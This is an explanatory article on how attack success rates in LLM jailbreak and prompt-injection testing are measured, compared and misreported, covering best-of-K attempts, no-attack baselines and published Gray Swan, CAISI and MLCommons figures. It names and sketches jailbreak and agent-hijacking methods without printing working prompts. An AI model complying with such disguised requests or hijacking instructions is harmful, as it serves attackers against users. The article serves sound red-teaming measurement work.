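# Attack success rates in LLM red-teaming: absolute and relative gains, and what comparisons between them show

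## What an attack success rate counts

Red-teaming a language model means testing it by attacking it. People or automated programs send the model requests that its developer wants it to refuse, some stated plainly and some disguised, and record how often it complies. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of tested cases in which a judge decides that the attack produced the unwanted behaviour. A tester who tries 200 harmful requests and gets compliance on 30 reports an ASR of 15%. "Success" means success for the attacker, so developers want a low ASR.

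The test starts from a base request, which is the harmful request in plain wording, such as a request for a phishing email. Most attacks change the wording to try to get the model to comply, but some keep the wording and change the settings under which the model runs. The target model, which is the model under test, responds to the request, and a judge decides whether the response counts as a success. The judge can be a person, a rule that searches the response for refusal phrases, or another language model applying written criteria. Attacks that get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse are called jailbreaks.

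The test also includes the target model's settings, such as the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message), the maximum response length, and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. A model gives nearly the same answer every time at a temperature of zero, but at higher temperatures it can refuse a request on one try and comply on the next, which is why the number of tries matters so much.

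Researchers use attack success rates to rank attacks, by trying several against one model, and to rank models, by trying the same attacks against each. Testing a new safeguard is also a ranking of models, because it compares the model before and after the change. Many red-teamers are looking only for proof that a weakness exists, and they don't need a rate, because one harmful response is enough. But Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that one success doesn't show how consistently the attack works across requests and models, or how much effort it takes.

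Some developers publish the complement of a success rate. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 gave harmless responses to 99.71% of harmful requests, which implies an attack success rate of 0.29%. Anthropic ran that test with a near-final version of the Claude.ai system prompt, so the figure describes the model together with that prompt.

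### Responses and requests

The formula is a plain fraction:

ASR = successes ÷ cases

The denominator is the difficult part of an attack success rate. Suppose a tester sends four base requests, once in each of three disguises. That produces twelve responses, and the judge marks four of them as successes.

| | Disguise A | Disguise B | Disguise C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request 1 | success | failure | failure |
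| Request 2 | success | success | failure |
| Request 3 | failure | failure | success |
| Request 4 | failure | failure | failure |

With the same model, disguises and judge, the ASR depends on what the tester counts. If each response is a case, the ASR is 4/12, or 33%. If the tester reports only the most successful disguise, the ASR is 2/4, or 50%, because disguise A succeeded on two of the four requests. If each request is a case, and counts as a success when any of its three responses does, the ASR is 3/4, or 75%.

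Papers report all of these under the same name. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, list six different quantities that jailbreaking papers report as an ASR. They consider the term misleading because it suggests a share of attacks, while the usual computation gives the share of attackers' goals (base requests) that succeeded in some form. More specific terms such as "Top-1" also vary in meaning between papers. In an evaluation of 17 jailbreak methods by Chu and colleagues, "Top-1" is the share of requests that succeeded under at least one variant of the attack (75% in the example). In the paper that introduced the GPTFuzzer attack, it is the success rate of the single best variant (50% in the example).

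Part of disguise A's lead may also be luck, because the tester chose it using the same four requests that produced the 50% rate. Testing it on new requests would remove that advantage. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore separate success rates on requests used to tune an attack from rates on new requests.

For most purposes, the main distinction is between a single-attempt rate, where each request gets one response, and a best-of-K rate, where each request gets up to K responses and counts as a success if any of them succeeds. The K responses can come from repeating the request, disguising it in K ways, or using K different settings of the target model. Testers often stop at the first success, which doesn't change the rate if the same judge decides when to stop and scores the responses. If a different judge scores the saved responses later, it sees none of the responses that would have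 followed the first judge's success.

### How the rate grows with the number of attempts

Let p be the probability that one attempt at a given request succeeds. One attempt then fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the probability that K of them all fail is 1 − p multiplied by itself K times, or (1 − p)^K. In every other outcome at least one attempt succeeds, so:

P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

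Take a request on which the attack works one time in a hundred, p = 0.01.

- With K = 1, the probability of success is 1%.
- With K = 90, 0.99^90 is about 0.40, so the probability is about 60%.
- With K = 392, 0.99^392 is about 0.02, so the probability is about 98%.

Making 392 attempts instead of one doesn't make the attack better or the model weaker. With this method, which has a 1% chance of success per attempt, an attacker needs 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one success.

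The formula rests on two assumptions, and real tests often break both. One is independence, which means that the outcome of one attempt does not affect the next. Repeating the same prompt to a model at a temperature of zero violates this completely, because the model repeats its first answer and further attempts add nothing. Adaptive attacks also violate it, because the attacker uses each refusal to write the next prompt, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed.

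The formula also assumes that p is fixed, so it can give the wrong result when applied to an average over many requests. Suppose that p is 0.02 for half of the requests and zero for the other half. The single-attempt rate is still 1%. After 392 attempts, nearly all of the requests in the first half have succeeded and none in the second half have, so the best-of-392 rate is about 50%, far below the 98% that the formula gives for a uniform p of 0.01.

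When attempts are independent, any error from putting the average p into 1 − (1 − p)^K is an overestimate of the best-of-K rate. The curve rises steeply near p = 0 and then flattens, so a request with p above the average raises the best-of-K rate by less than a request equally far below the average lowers it. For a given average p, any spread in difficulty therefore lowers the best-of-K rate. Without results for individual requests, nobody can reliably convert a single-attempt rate into a best-of-K rate, or the other way round.

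### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft Research compare ASRs by analogy with clinical trials. In their hypothetical trial, 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% of patients on the standard one. The difference among those patients is indisputable. Calling the new treatment superior is a larger claim, because it extends to patients who were never in the trial. It uses the two observed percentages as estimates of survival probabilities in a wider population. Statisticians call the quantity being estimated the estimand.

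An ASR is an estimate in the same sense. A tester observes a rate on, say, 100 requests with a particular judge. The estimand is the probability that the attack really succeeds on a request from the whole class that the tester cares about. To pin that probability down, the tester has to specify three things, which the paper groups under the name "probabilistic threat model":

- the true criterion of success, for which the judge is a stand-in;
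- the population of harmful requests, for which the test set is a stand-in;
- the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker can see and change.

The tester also has to say how the results of separate attempts add up to success or failure on a request.

The paper uses this to derive two conditions that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that comparing the two estimands be relevant to the claim. A trial that compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one would fail this condition, and recruiting more patients would not help. The second, measurement validity, requires that each observed rate be a sound measurement of its own estimand.

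A faulty test set can by itself undermine measurement validity. Chu and colleagues reported that jailbreaks in their "Political Activities" category reached an ASR of over 0.80 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the category's ten requests against OpenAI's policy and found that complying would clearly violate it for one request, would be borderline for seven, and would not violate it for two. Several requests only ask whether the model can do something, so a model can answer "yes" without doing it. A high success rate on such requests is poor evidence of a safety failure. Judges can also undermine validity if they make more mistakes on one model's responses than on another's.

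Comparing ASRs between risk categories may not be meaningful even when every request is harmful, because a test set might contain crude requests about one subject and subtle ones about another. A higher ASR for adult content than for crime may then reflect the difficulty of the requests. The comparison is more meaningful if the requests in each category are a fair sample of what users send. It then shows which kind of harmful request a deployed model complies with more often in ordinary use, but not which kind of safeguard is weaker in itself.

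The paper's main example of incoherent estimands comes from a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues. They compared their own attack, generation exploitation, which varies the target model's sampling settings, with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which adds a machine-optimised string to the request. On Meta's open model Llama 2 13B Chat, they reported an ASR of 0.89 for generation exploitation and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that their attack was more effective.

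The two rates count different things. For generation exploitation, Huang and colleagues ran each request under 49 settings and drew 8 responses under each, which makes 392 responses per request. A scoring model picked the most promising of the 392, and the judge ruled on that one. For GCG, they optimised the added string over 500 steps, took the final string, and drew a single response. So 0.31 is a single-attempt rate, while 0.89 is in effect a best-of-392 rate. (The separate scoring model makes only a modest difference: Chouldechova and colleagues found in their own runs that letting the judge do the picking raised the rate a little.)

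With 392 attempts, an attack that works one time in a hundred succeeds at least once about 98% of the time. If all requests were equally difficult and attempts independent, a single-attempt probability of about 0.6% would be enough to produce the 0.89. The real average was probably higher, because requests differ, but the published comparison doesn't establish that average or show which attack is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a more even test, which would count GCG as successful if any of 392 of the 500 strings it generates along the way succeeds.

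They also tested how much of the gain from generation exploitation came from the settings and how much from how successes were counted. They drew 49 responses per request under each of the 49 settings, using the same 100 requests as Huang and colleagues and the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2. The single-attempt rate stayed near 0.2 under almost every setting and changed only at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate climbed as the temperature rose.

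The explanation is again the spread of p across requests. Two settings can have the same single-attempt rate of 20% but very different best-of-49 rates. If the model always complies with 20 of the 100 requests and never with the other 80, its best-of-49 rate is also 20%. If it has a 20% chance of complying with each request on every attempt, its best-of-49 rate is above 99.99%. The Llama 2 results lie between these extremes. A higher temperature lowered the chance of success on many requests, but it raised the chance on others from practically zero to slightly above zero, and even a small chance per attempt makes a success within 49 attempts much more likely. The settings that Huang and colleagues had singled out as more dangerous made at least one harmful response in 49 attempts more likely, even for plain requests with no attack applied, but for the most part they did not make a given response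 more likely to be harmful.

### A ranking that reversed

Nobody has published success rates for GCG and generation exploitation measured under the same conditions. Nguyen and colleagues, at the University of Oldenburg and Chalmers University of Technology, provide an example of the same two attacks being tested on the same model under two different protocols. Their main study ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), using 50 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests.

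The follow-up covers two of the attacks on one of those models, Vicuna-7B. DeepInception wraps the request in layers of fiction, and the rewriting attack rephrases it over several rounds. The researchers used the language model Qwen3-30B as the judge, with the scoring criteria of StrongREJECT, a published benchmark that scores how specific and convincing a response is and gives no credit for a refusal.

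| | DeepInception | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Original protocol | 32% (one response per request) | 64% (five searches of up to five rounds each) |
| Revised protocol | 66% (five responses per request) | 16% (one search of up to five rounds) |

Rewriting led DeepInception by 32 percentage points under the original protocol and trailed it by 50 under the revised one. Out of 50 requests, DeepInception's successes rose from 16 to 33, while rewriting's fell from 32 to 8. Someone who read only one row of the table would see a clear ranking and not know that it could reverse under a different protocol.

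The cause of the reversal is harder to identify. For DeepInception, the researchers changed only the number of responses, so the extra attempts are the natural explanation for its rise. A uniform p of 0.32 would give a success rate of about 85% in five attempts under the fixed-p formula. The researchers observed only 66%, as one would expect if some requests are much harder than others.

For rewriting, the cap on responses fell from 25 to 5, and the number of separate searches fell from five to one. Each round of rewriting builds on the previous one, so a single search has only one starting point and may stay stuck there. The fall from 64% to 16% could come from fewer responses, fewer starting points, or both. Running five searches of one round each would have kept the cap at five responses but added starting points, which would have helped separate the two effects. Nguyen and colleagues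 say that the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the response limit.

The shared cap of five responses does not make the attacks fully comparable, because rewriting also uses computation outside the cap when it calls a model to rephrase the request and check for refusals. The researchers did not repeat the full experiment to measure variation between runs, and they make no claim of statistical significance. They also had not independently checked the judge's accuracy. With 50 requests, a difference of a few points would mean little. An 82-point swing in the gap is much harder to attribute to chance, although its exact size is only a rough estimate.

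The right protocol depends on whether the attacker can send one message or hundreds. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting success at several numbers of attempts, ideally as a curve, so that readers can find the rate for the attacker they have in mind.

### How developers report attack success

Some developers now publish part of such a curve in system cards, the documents in which a developer describes its tests of a model around the time of release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July 2026, is a recent example. Its clearest figures by number of attempts concern prompt injection, an attack related to jailbreaking in which the attacker hides instructions in material the model will encounter during a task, such as a web page or an email. The attack succeeds if the model acts on those instructions against the user's wishes.

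Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives results from one such benchmark, by the security firm Gray Swan. The attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with a single attempt and in 2.0% within 15 attempts. For the earlier Opus 4.8, the rates were 0.5% and 5.5%. The improvement is therefore 0.3 percentage points at one attempt and 3.5 points at 15. The comparison with other companies' models uses the rate within 15 attempts, which was 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ten times the rate for Opus 5.

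Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described that model as similar to Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection evaluation in the card. Gray Swan also publishes its own rates. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, the firm's public tracker gives the probability of compromise across 15 different attacks, which ranges from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. "Fifteen different attacks" may describe the same procedure as "fifteen attempts", but fifteen tries with one attack and one try with each of fifteen attacks measure different things. A model with one unusual weakness could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

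The number of attempts also changes from card to card. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63% at 100 on a Gray Swan benchmark. For Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports rates up to the 200th attempt. Comparing Opus 4.5's 63% with Opus 5's 2.0% would therefore exaggerate the progress between them, because the older model faced 100 attempts and the newer one 15.

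An attack success rate depends on the test conditions, so no single figure describes a Claude model. VentureBeat reports that in a constrained coding environment, the attack on Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without Anthropic's additional safeguards and 57.1% with them. For Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, VentureBeat reports a single-attempt rate of 7.03% against an adaptive attacker, and 2.09% with safeguards on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites a rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios for Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software.

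Cards that report rates for both one attempt and K attempts can also be used to check the formula for repeated attempts. The table below compares each published K-attempt rate with the rate calculated from the published single-attempt rate p using 1 − (1 − p)^K, which assumes that every case is equally difficult.

| Model and test | Single-attempt rate | K | Formula | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
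| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The published rate is always lower than the formula's result, and the gap is widest when K is large. Rounding in the single-attempt rates explains some, but not all, of the gap for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. This pattern would appear if cases differed in difficulty, with some attacks succeeding early and others failing on every attempt. It would also appear if attempts resembled one another, since an attack that had failed once would then be likely to fail again. The published rates do not distinguish between these explanations.

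The error is just as large in the other direction. Working back from the 63% for Opus 4.5 at 100 attempts with the same formula gives a single-attempt rate of about 1%, but the measured rate was 4.7%.

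## The no-attack baseline

An attack success rate does not by itself show how much the attack achieved. If a model complies with 40 of 100 disguised requests, the disguise may be responsible for all 40 successes, or the model might have complied with most of those requests in plain wording. To find out, testers also send the base requests without the attack. The baseline rate, b, is the share of these that the judge counts as successes. The attacked rate, a, is the share that succeeds when testers apply the attack to the same requests. The attack's gain is the change from b to a.

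The comparison is easiest to interpret when only the attack changes. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first in plain wording and then in disguises taken from known attacks. It sent each version as a separate single message under the same settings, and the same judge scored the responses by the same rules. Each response counted as one case, so neither version's success rate benefited from extra attempts.

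The rules came from AILuminate, MLCommons' general safety benchmark. Maple and colleagues argue that this matters because most jailbreak studies use their own definitions of harm. A baseline scored with such a definition can't be related to the same model's results on a separate safety test.

### Four things called a baseline

Many published comparisons are harder to interpret, partly because researchers use the word "baseline" for different things.

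| Baseline | What the gain over it measures |
|---|---|
| The plain request, sent once | The effect of the whole attack, including any extra attempts it gets |
| The plain request, with as many attempts and the same settings as the attack (a matched baseline) | The effect of the attack beyond those extra attempts |
| A harmless rewording of the request | The effect of the disguise beyond a mere change of length or format |
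| An earlier attack | The improvement of a new attack over an old one |

A harmless rewording is a useful comparison because an attack changes many features of a request at once, including its length. In *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested 17 attacks using plain requests that averaged about 15 tokens (words or pieces of words). The jailbreak prompts they collected from the internet averaged about 677 tokens. A model might respond differently to any prompt that long, regardless of its content. A tester could check for this by surrounding the plain request with neutral text of the same length as a control.

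The closest proposal to this in the literature is from Chouldechova and colleagues, who suggest comparing new attacks with Best-of-N, a method that randomly changes the request on every attempt. That would show whether a sophisticated disguise works better than random changes. But Best-of-N is itself a published attack, so it is a tougher comparison than a harmless rewording would be.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses an earlier attack as its baseline. CAISI, part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology, studied agent hijacking, which is prompt injection aimed at AI agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools). Each test pairs a legitimate task with a hidden malicious one, and the attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

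CAISI tested an agent running on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024. CAISI started from AgentDojo, an open-source test framework from ETH Zurich that includes its own attacks. The strongest of these "baseline attacks" succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using some of the user tasks in one of AgentDojo's four simulated environments. On tasks they had held back, the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

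The 70-point difference is the new attack's improvement over the old one. The gain over no attack at all is probably closer to 81 points, because an agent is unlikely to send the user's files to a stranger without hidden instructions to do so. The old attack's 11% success rate also depends on how well the developer has dealt with known attacks. CAISI found the upgraded model much more robust against the earlier attacks than the previous version was. As developers learn to block an old attack, its success rate falls, so a new attack can show a larger gain over it without being any stronger.

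CAISI's report also shows why a new attack and the earlier attack it is compared with need the same number of attempts. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate was 57% with a single attempt and 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times. The attacks were the same, so the extra 23 percentage points came from repetition. Repetition did not raise the rate further because some cases were harder than others. For example, the agent often ran a malicious script but was much less likely to steal the user's files and demand a ransom.

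### Giving the plain request as many attempts

Repetition matters just as much when the baseline is the plain request. If an attack gets five responses per request, Nguyen and colleagues recommend sending the plain request five times as well as once. Testers can then see what happens when someone simply asks once, and how much of the attack's gain someone could get by asking again. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend counting separately any extra model calls used to construct the attack, since the plain request needs none.

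Chouldechova and colleagues tried this with the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues' study. In that study, Llama 2 7B Chat complied with 31% of plain requests when each was tried once. The strongest attack, LAA, which combines a written template with an automatically searched string, reached 88%. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the study's attack rates as the best of about 50 attempts, and Chu and colleagues did allow up to 50 modifications of a prompt per request.

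Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain request 50 times at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% of the requests got at least one response that counted as a success. LAA's gain is 57 points over the single-response baseline but only 5 points over this repeated one. GCG reached 56% on the same model in Chu and colleagues' test, which is 25 points above the single-response baseline but 27 points below the repeated one.

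The 5-point figure is a rough estimate because the two studies used different judges. Chu and colleagues used GPT-4 with written criteria, while Chouldechova and colleagues used a smaller classifier from the generation exploitation study. They say that this rules out a direct comparison, although they expect the judges to agree on most responses. The temperature was also unusual, and the paper is inconsistent about which model was used for these requests. The main text names Llama 2 7B Chat, but an appendix on the experimental set-up names the 13B version. If the 83% came from the larger model, it is not a baseline for LAA's 88%.

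Chu and colleagues' own results allow a comparison under the same judge. For one of their 17 attacks, generation exploitation, they drew 50 responses to each plain request, each under different settings, and counted the request as a success if any response succeeded. This is close to a repeated plain-request baseline, and GPT-4 judged it by the same criteria as LAA. The table uses their published rates for the five models on which they tried both methods.

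| Model | Plain request, one response | Plain request, 50 settings | LAA | Gain over one response | Gain over 50 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 52% | 95% | 100% | 48 points | 5 points |
| ChatGLM3 | 38% | 80% | 93% | 55 points | 13 points |
| Llama 2 | 31% | 72% | 88% | 57 points | 16 points |
| Llama 3 | 39% | 50% | 88% | 49 points | 38 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 39% | 44% | 55% | 16 points | 11 points |

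On Llama 2, LAA's gain falls from 57 points over the single-response baseline to 16 over the repeated baseline, which is still more than the 5 points left in the other comparison. LAA seems to affect Llama 2 most when measured against the single-response baseline, but Llama 3 most when measured against the repeated baseline, where varying the settings adds only 11 points to the plain request's success rate. The repeated baseline is only an approximate match for LAA, which did not vary the settings. Many of the rates also have a reported spread of several points, so a difference such as 13 against 16 means little.

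Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar experiment at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models on one's own computer. They sent each of their 50 AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times in its original wording. With one response per request, the same model had a baseline of 0% under all three of their judges. The next table compares both baselines with the best result from the eight attacks in their main study on this model.

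| Judge | Plain request, one response | Best of the eight attacks | Plain request, 100 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 0% | 92% (translation into rare languages) | 100% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 0% | 60% (PAIR) | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT criteria | 0% | 30% (DeepInception) | 50% |

Under every judge, repeating the plain request 100 times did better than the best attack. The attacks had far fewer attempts, though, so this doesn't show that they are useless. Translation got four responses per request, PAIR got up to nine, and DeepInception got one. For DeepInception, the single plain response is the matched baseline, so its 30-point gain is valid. For the other two, a matched baseline would lie somewhere between the 0% for one plain response and the rate for 100, but the published figures don't show where.

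The judges differ so much that it is also unclear how many of the repeated requests really succeeded. The search for refusal phrases counts a response as a success if it contains none of the phrases on its list. A rate of 100% therefore means only that every request got at least one response without a listed phrase, and some of those responses were incoherent text containing words from the request. When one of the researchers read the responses, about 42% of the requests seemed to have at least one real success. Nguyen and colleagues call this an informal observation because the researcher had no fixed criteria, but the figure is close to the 50% from Qwen3, and the researcher largely agreed with the successes that Qwen3 had counted.

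Chouldechova and colleagues got their 83% with the same classifier that gave 80% here. If it overcounted successes to a similar degree on their 160 requests, the 83% is too high and LAA's real gain over the repeated baseline is larger than 5 points. That would be consistent with the 16-point gain in the comparison with a single judge.

Even the lower estimates show that a model with a 0% baseline on one response can still pose a large risk. A user who made each request to Llama 2 once would have seen only refusals, yet roughly half of the requests appear to have produced a harmful response within 100 tries. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may make harmful responses less likely without ruling them out. They treat this as a hypothesis because some of the extra successes could be incoherent text that the judge counted as harmful.

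### What a high baseline can mean

A high baseline can mean that the model is unsafe or that the requests are harmless. In Chu and colleagues' study, the baselines ran from 31% for Llama 2 to 52% for Vicuna, and the researchers concluded that none of the eight models fully resisted harmful questions. But the 31% is hard to reconcile with Llama 2's 0% on single AdvBench requests. The two studies used different settings and judges, which may explain part of the difference, but the requests are a more likely explanation for most of it.

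Baselines in Chu and colleagues' study also varied widely between categories of request. The rates below are averaged over the eight models, and the rates with an attack are also averaged over the attacks.

| Category | Plain requests | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI usage disclosure | 94% | 64% |
| Impersonation | 88% | 61% |
| Political activities | 86% | 67% |
| Adult content | 83% | 61% |
| Malicious software | 15% | 44% |
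| Physical harm | 10% | 40% |
| Hate, unfairness or harassment | 6% | 38% |

These models refused nearly all plain requests about hate and answered nearly all of those about AI disclosure, so a willingness to comply with anything doesn't explain the high baselines in some categories. When Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests, they found that many asked for nothing a provider's usage policy would forbid, which is a simpler explanation than developers putting less effort into some categories. The adult content category, for example, included questions about how to use adult dating apps successfully and how adult websites charge for subscriptions, which the models are meant to answer.

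Only one of the ten requests in the political category clearly violated OpenAI's policy. It was a question about how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages, and Llama 3 refused it. Llama 3's responses to the others were often bland or incomplete. It produced a generic template, with blanks for the candidate's name and office, when asked whether it could provide persuasive scripts for calling constituents. It replied with a request for more details when asked whether it could write policy proposals for a candidate. A model that refused only the clear violation and answered the other nine would have a baseline of 90%, close to the 86% that Chu and colleagues reported as a sign of weakness.

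Chu and colleagues had two people check that every request violated its category, but they used a policy combined from those of five companies, while Chouldechova and colleagues applied only OpenAI's. Reasonable people could disagree about the seven borderline requests. For example, OpenAI's policy forbade "facilitating" political campaigning, which might or might not cover general advice on how to campaign. So some of the high baselines reflect disagreement about what counts as harmful, though it is much harder to defend classing the dating-app questions as violations.

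Harmless requests also limit the gain that an attack can show. If 30 of 100 requests are harmless and the model answers all of them without an attack, even a perfect attack can raise the success rate by only 70 percentage points. This makes the attack look weaker than it is.

The way testers select requests can raise or lower a baseline even when every request is harmful. MLCommons tried about 12,000 requests on 12 models and kept only those to which at least two models gave unsafe responses, as evidence that the request could cause harm. From these, it picked the 75 in each hazard category that the most models had handled safely, and two reviewers chose the final 24. The aim was to find harmful requests that most models refused, so that an attack would have refusals to overcome.

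During selection, every chosen request drew unsafe responses at least 2 times out of 12, or 17%. The eight models in the final test gave unsafe responses to 11.08% of the plain requests. The rate may be lower because the models in the two rounds differ in safety, or because some requests passed the filter by luck or through a judging error. Either way, the 11.08% applies to requests chosen to be difficult in a particular way and does not estimate how often these models give unsafe responses to harmful requests in general.

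### When the rate falls under attack

Attacks sometimes do worse than no attack. On Llama 3, the 17 attacks in Chu and colleagues' study had an average success rate of 29%, against a baseline of 39%, and ten of them fell below the baseline. Maple and colleagues found lower unsafe-response rates under attack than at baseline for three of eight models and one of 11 hazard categories.

They offer three possible explanations, which their data can't tell apart:

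- the model fails to understand the disguised request, so it gives a harmless or irrelevant answer;
- the judge fails to decode or understand the answer, so it misses a real success;
- the model recognises the disguise as an attack and refuses.

Chu and colleagues' results for requests translated into Zulu fit the first explanation. Translation raised the success rate from 38% to 76% on GPT-4, but lowered it from 52% to 18% on Vicuna and from 38% to 4% on ChatGLM3. Chu and colleagues attribute the difference to language ability, since GPT-4 can read Zulu well enough to answer and the smaller models can't. Maple and colleagues describe the same pattern as a threshold in ability. Below the threshold, an attack fails because the model can't understand the request, and above it the attack works unless safety training also covers the disguised request.

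Nguyen and colleagues found direct evidence of such misunderstandings when they tested translation into four languages, including Zulu, on Vicuna. They read one response for each of the 50 requests, chosen by the classifier's scoring model. In 31 of them, Vicuna just translated the request back into English, apparently because it took translation to be the task. The attack lowered the success rate from 24% to 6% as measured by the Qwen3 judge, but raised it from 30% to 100% as measured by the search for refusal phrases, because a translated request contains no refusal.

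That example also shows how a judge can change the sign of a gain. In the case Maple and colleagues have in mind, the error is in the opposite direction, and the reported rate is too low. Some disguises lead the model to answer in code or another unusual form. Under MLCommons' rules, such an answer is still harmful if a user could decode it, but a judge that can't decode it will miss the harm.

Llama 3 seems to have refused prompts that used AIM, a jailbreak widely circulated online, because it recognized the disguise, even when they contained requests it would otherwise have answered. AIM succeeded on 99% of requests with Vicuna and GPT-3.5 but on none with Llama 3, which complied with 39% of the same requests when they were worded plainly. Llama 3 has no general difficulty with elaborate English prompts, since LAA, which also uses one, succeeded against it 88% of the time.

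A tester could separate these explanations by putting harmless requests into the same disguise. A model that can't understand the disguise would give irrelevant answers, and one that has learned to reject the disguise would refuse. One that understands the disguise and responds to the content would answer normally. People could then read a sample of the responses to the harmful requests to see whether the judge had missed any successes. Maple and colleagues make a related point about developers who train models to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the request is benign. They advise reading safety results alongside capability measures, since a system that does nothing would get a perfect safety score.

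Harmless requests in the test set can make a real gain look like a loss. Suppose a test has 60 harmful requests and 40 harmless ones, and the judge counts any answer as a success. When the requests are worded plainly, the model answers all 40 harmless ones and 3 harmful ones, so the baseline is 43%. When the requests are disguised, the model answers only 20 harmless ones, because it misunderstands or rejects the rest, but it complies with 18 harmful ones, so the attacked rate is 38%. The attack appears to have lowered the success rate by 5 points, although compliance with harmful requests has risen sixfold.

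Chu and colleagues' categories show a similar pattern. Under attack, the average rate fell by 19 points or more in the four high-baseline categories in the table above and rose by 29 points or more in the three low-baseline ones. An average over all categories mixes the two effects. It also gives strong attacks no more weight than weak ones, which an attacker would avoid. On Llama 3, the average attack succeeded less often than a plain request, but LAA's success rate was 49 points higher than the plain request's.

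A negative gain is also little protection against an attacker who can choose what to send, because the attacker can use plain wording for any request that fails in disguise but succeeds without it. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the outcome for each request, to show which requests succeed without an attack and which succeed only with it. For example, two attacks on 100 requests can both raise the success rate from 40% to 50%, one by adding 10 successes and losing none, the other by adding 40 and losing 30. An attacker who tried both the plain and disguised versions of each request would succeed on 50 requests with the first attack and 80 with the second.

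## Five ways to state the gain from an attack

Testers who have a baseline rate b and an attacked rate a for the same requests can state the change in five ways. In the MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, disguising the requests raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%. This is a gain of 7.57 percentage points, a 68% increase in unsafe responses, an 8.5% fall in safe ones, and a rise in the odds of an unsafe response by a factor of 1.84. The fifth measure, the share of refusals overturned, is also 8.5% because it always equals the relative fall in safe responses, so the five measures use only four distinct scales.

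All of these figures are correct, but readers will probably think the attacks did more damage if they see "68% more" than if they see "8.5% fewer".

### What MLCommons tested

The 264 base requests cover 11 hazards, with 24 requests for each. Three of the eight models have at most 31 billion parameters. Every model received every request in plain wording, which gives 192 baseline responses for each hazard and 2,112 overall. MLCommons then disguised the same requests using twelve known attacks, but left one attack out of the results because of a limitation in the judge.

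The judge is a set of language models that score each response from 0 to 2 on two criteria: whether the response treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and whether it gives information that would help someone carry it out. A score of 2 on either criterion makes the response unsafe, although only the second criterion applies to privacy and sexual content. Every other response counts as safe, including a change of subject or an answer too vague to use. In the formulas below, "refusal" means any response the judge counts as safe, whether or not the model openly declined.

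Maple and colleagues report the result as a Resilience Gap, the safe-response rate at baseline minus the rate under attack. The overall gap is 88.92% − 81.35%, or 7.57 percentage points. It equals the rise in the unsafe-response rate, because (1 − b) − (1 − a) = a − b.

The 18.65% is an average over strong and weak attacks. Attacks that used role-play or ready-made templates got unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and those that asked for the answer in a particular format did so 32.8% of the time. Four other categories, including encoded text and direct orders to ignore the rules, ranged from 12.0% to 14.9%. Compared with the overall baseline, the role-play and template attacks gained about 25 percentage points and the weakest category gained about one. These gains are approximate because MLCommons doesn't disclose which requests it used with which attack, and the baseline may differ between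 those sets of requests.

### The formulas

The results in this table use MLCommons' overall rates, b = 0.1108 and a = 0.1865.

| Measure | Formula | What it measures | Possible values | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | a − b | Extra successes per 100 requests | −100 to 100 points | 7.57 points |
| Relative increase | (a − b)/b | Extra successes per 100 baseline successes | −100% to (1 − b)/b | 68% |
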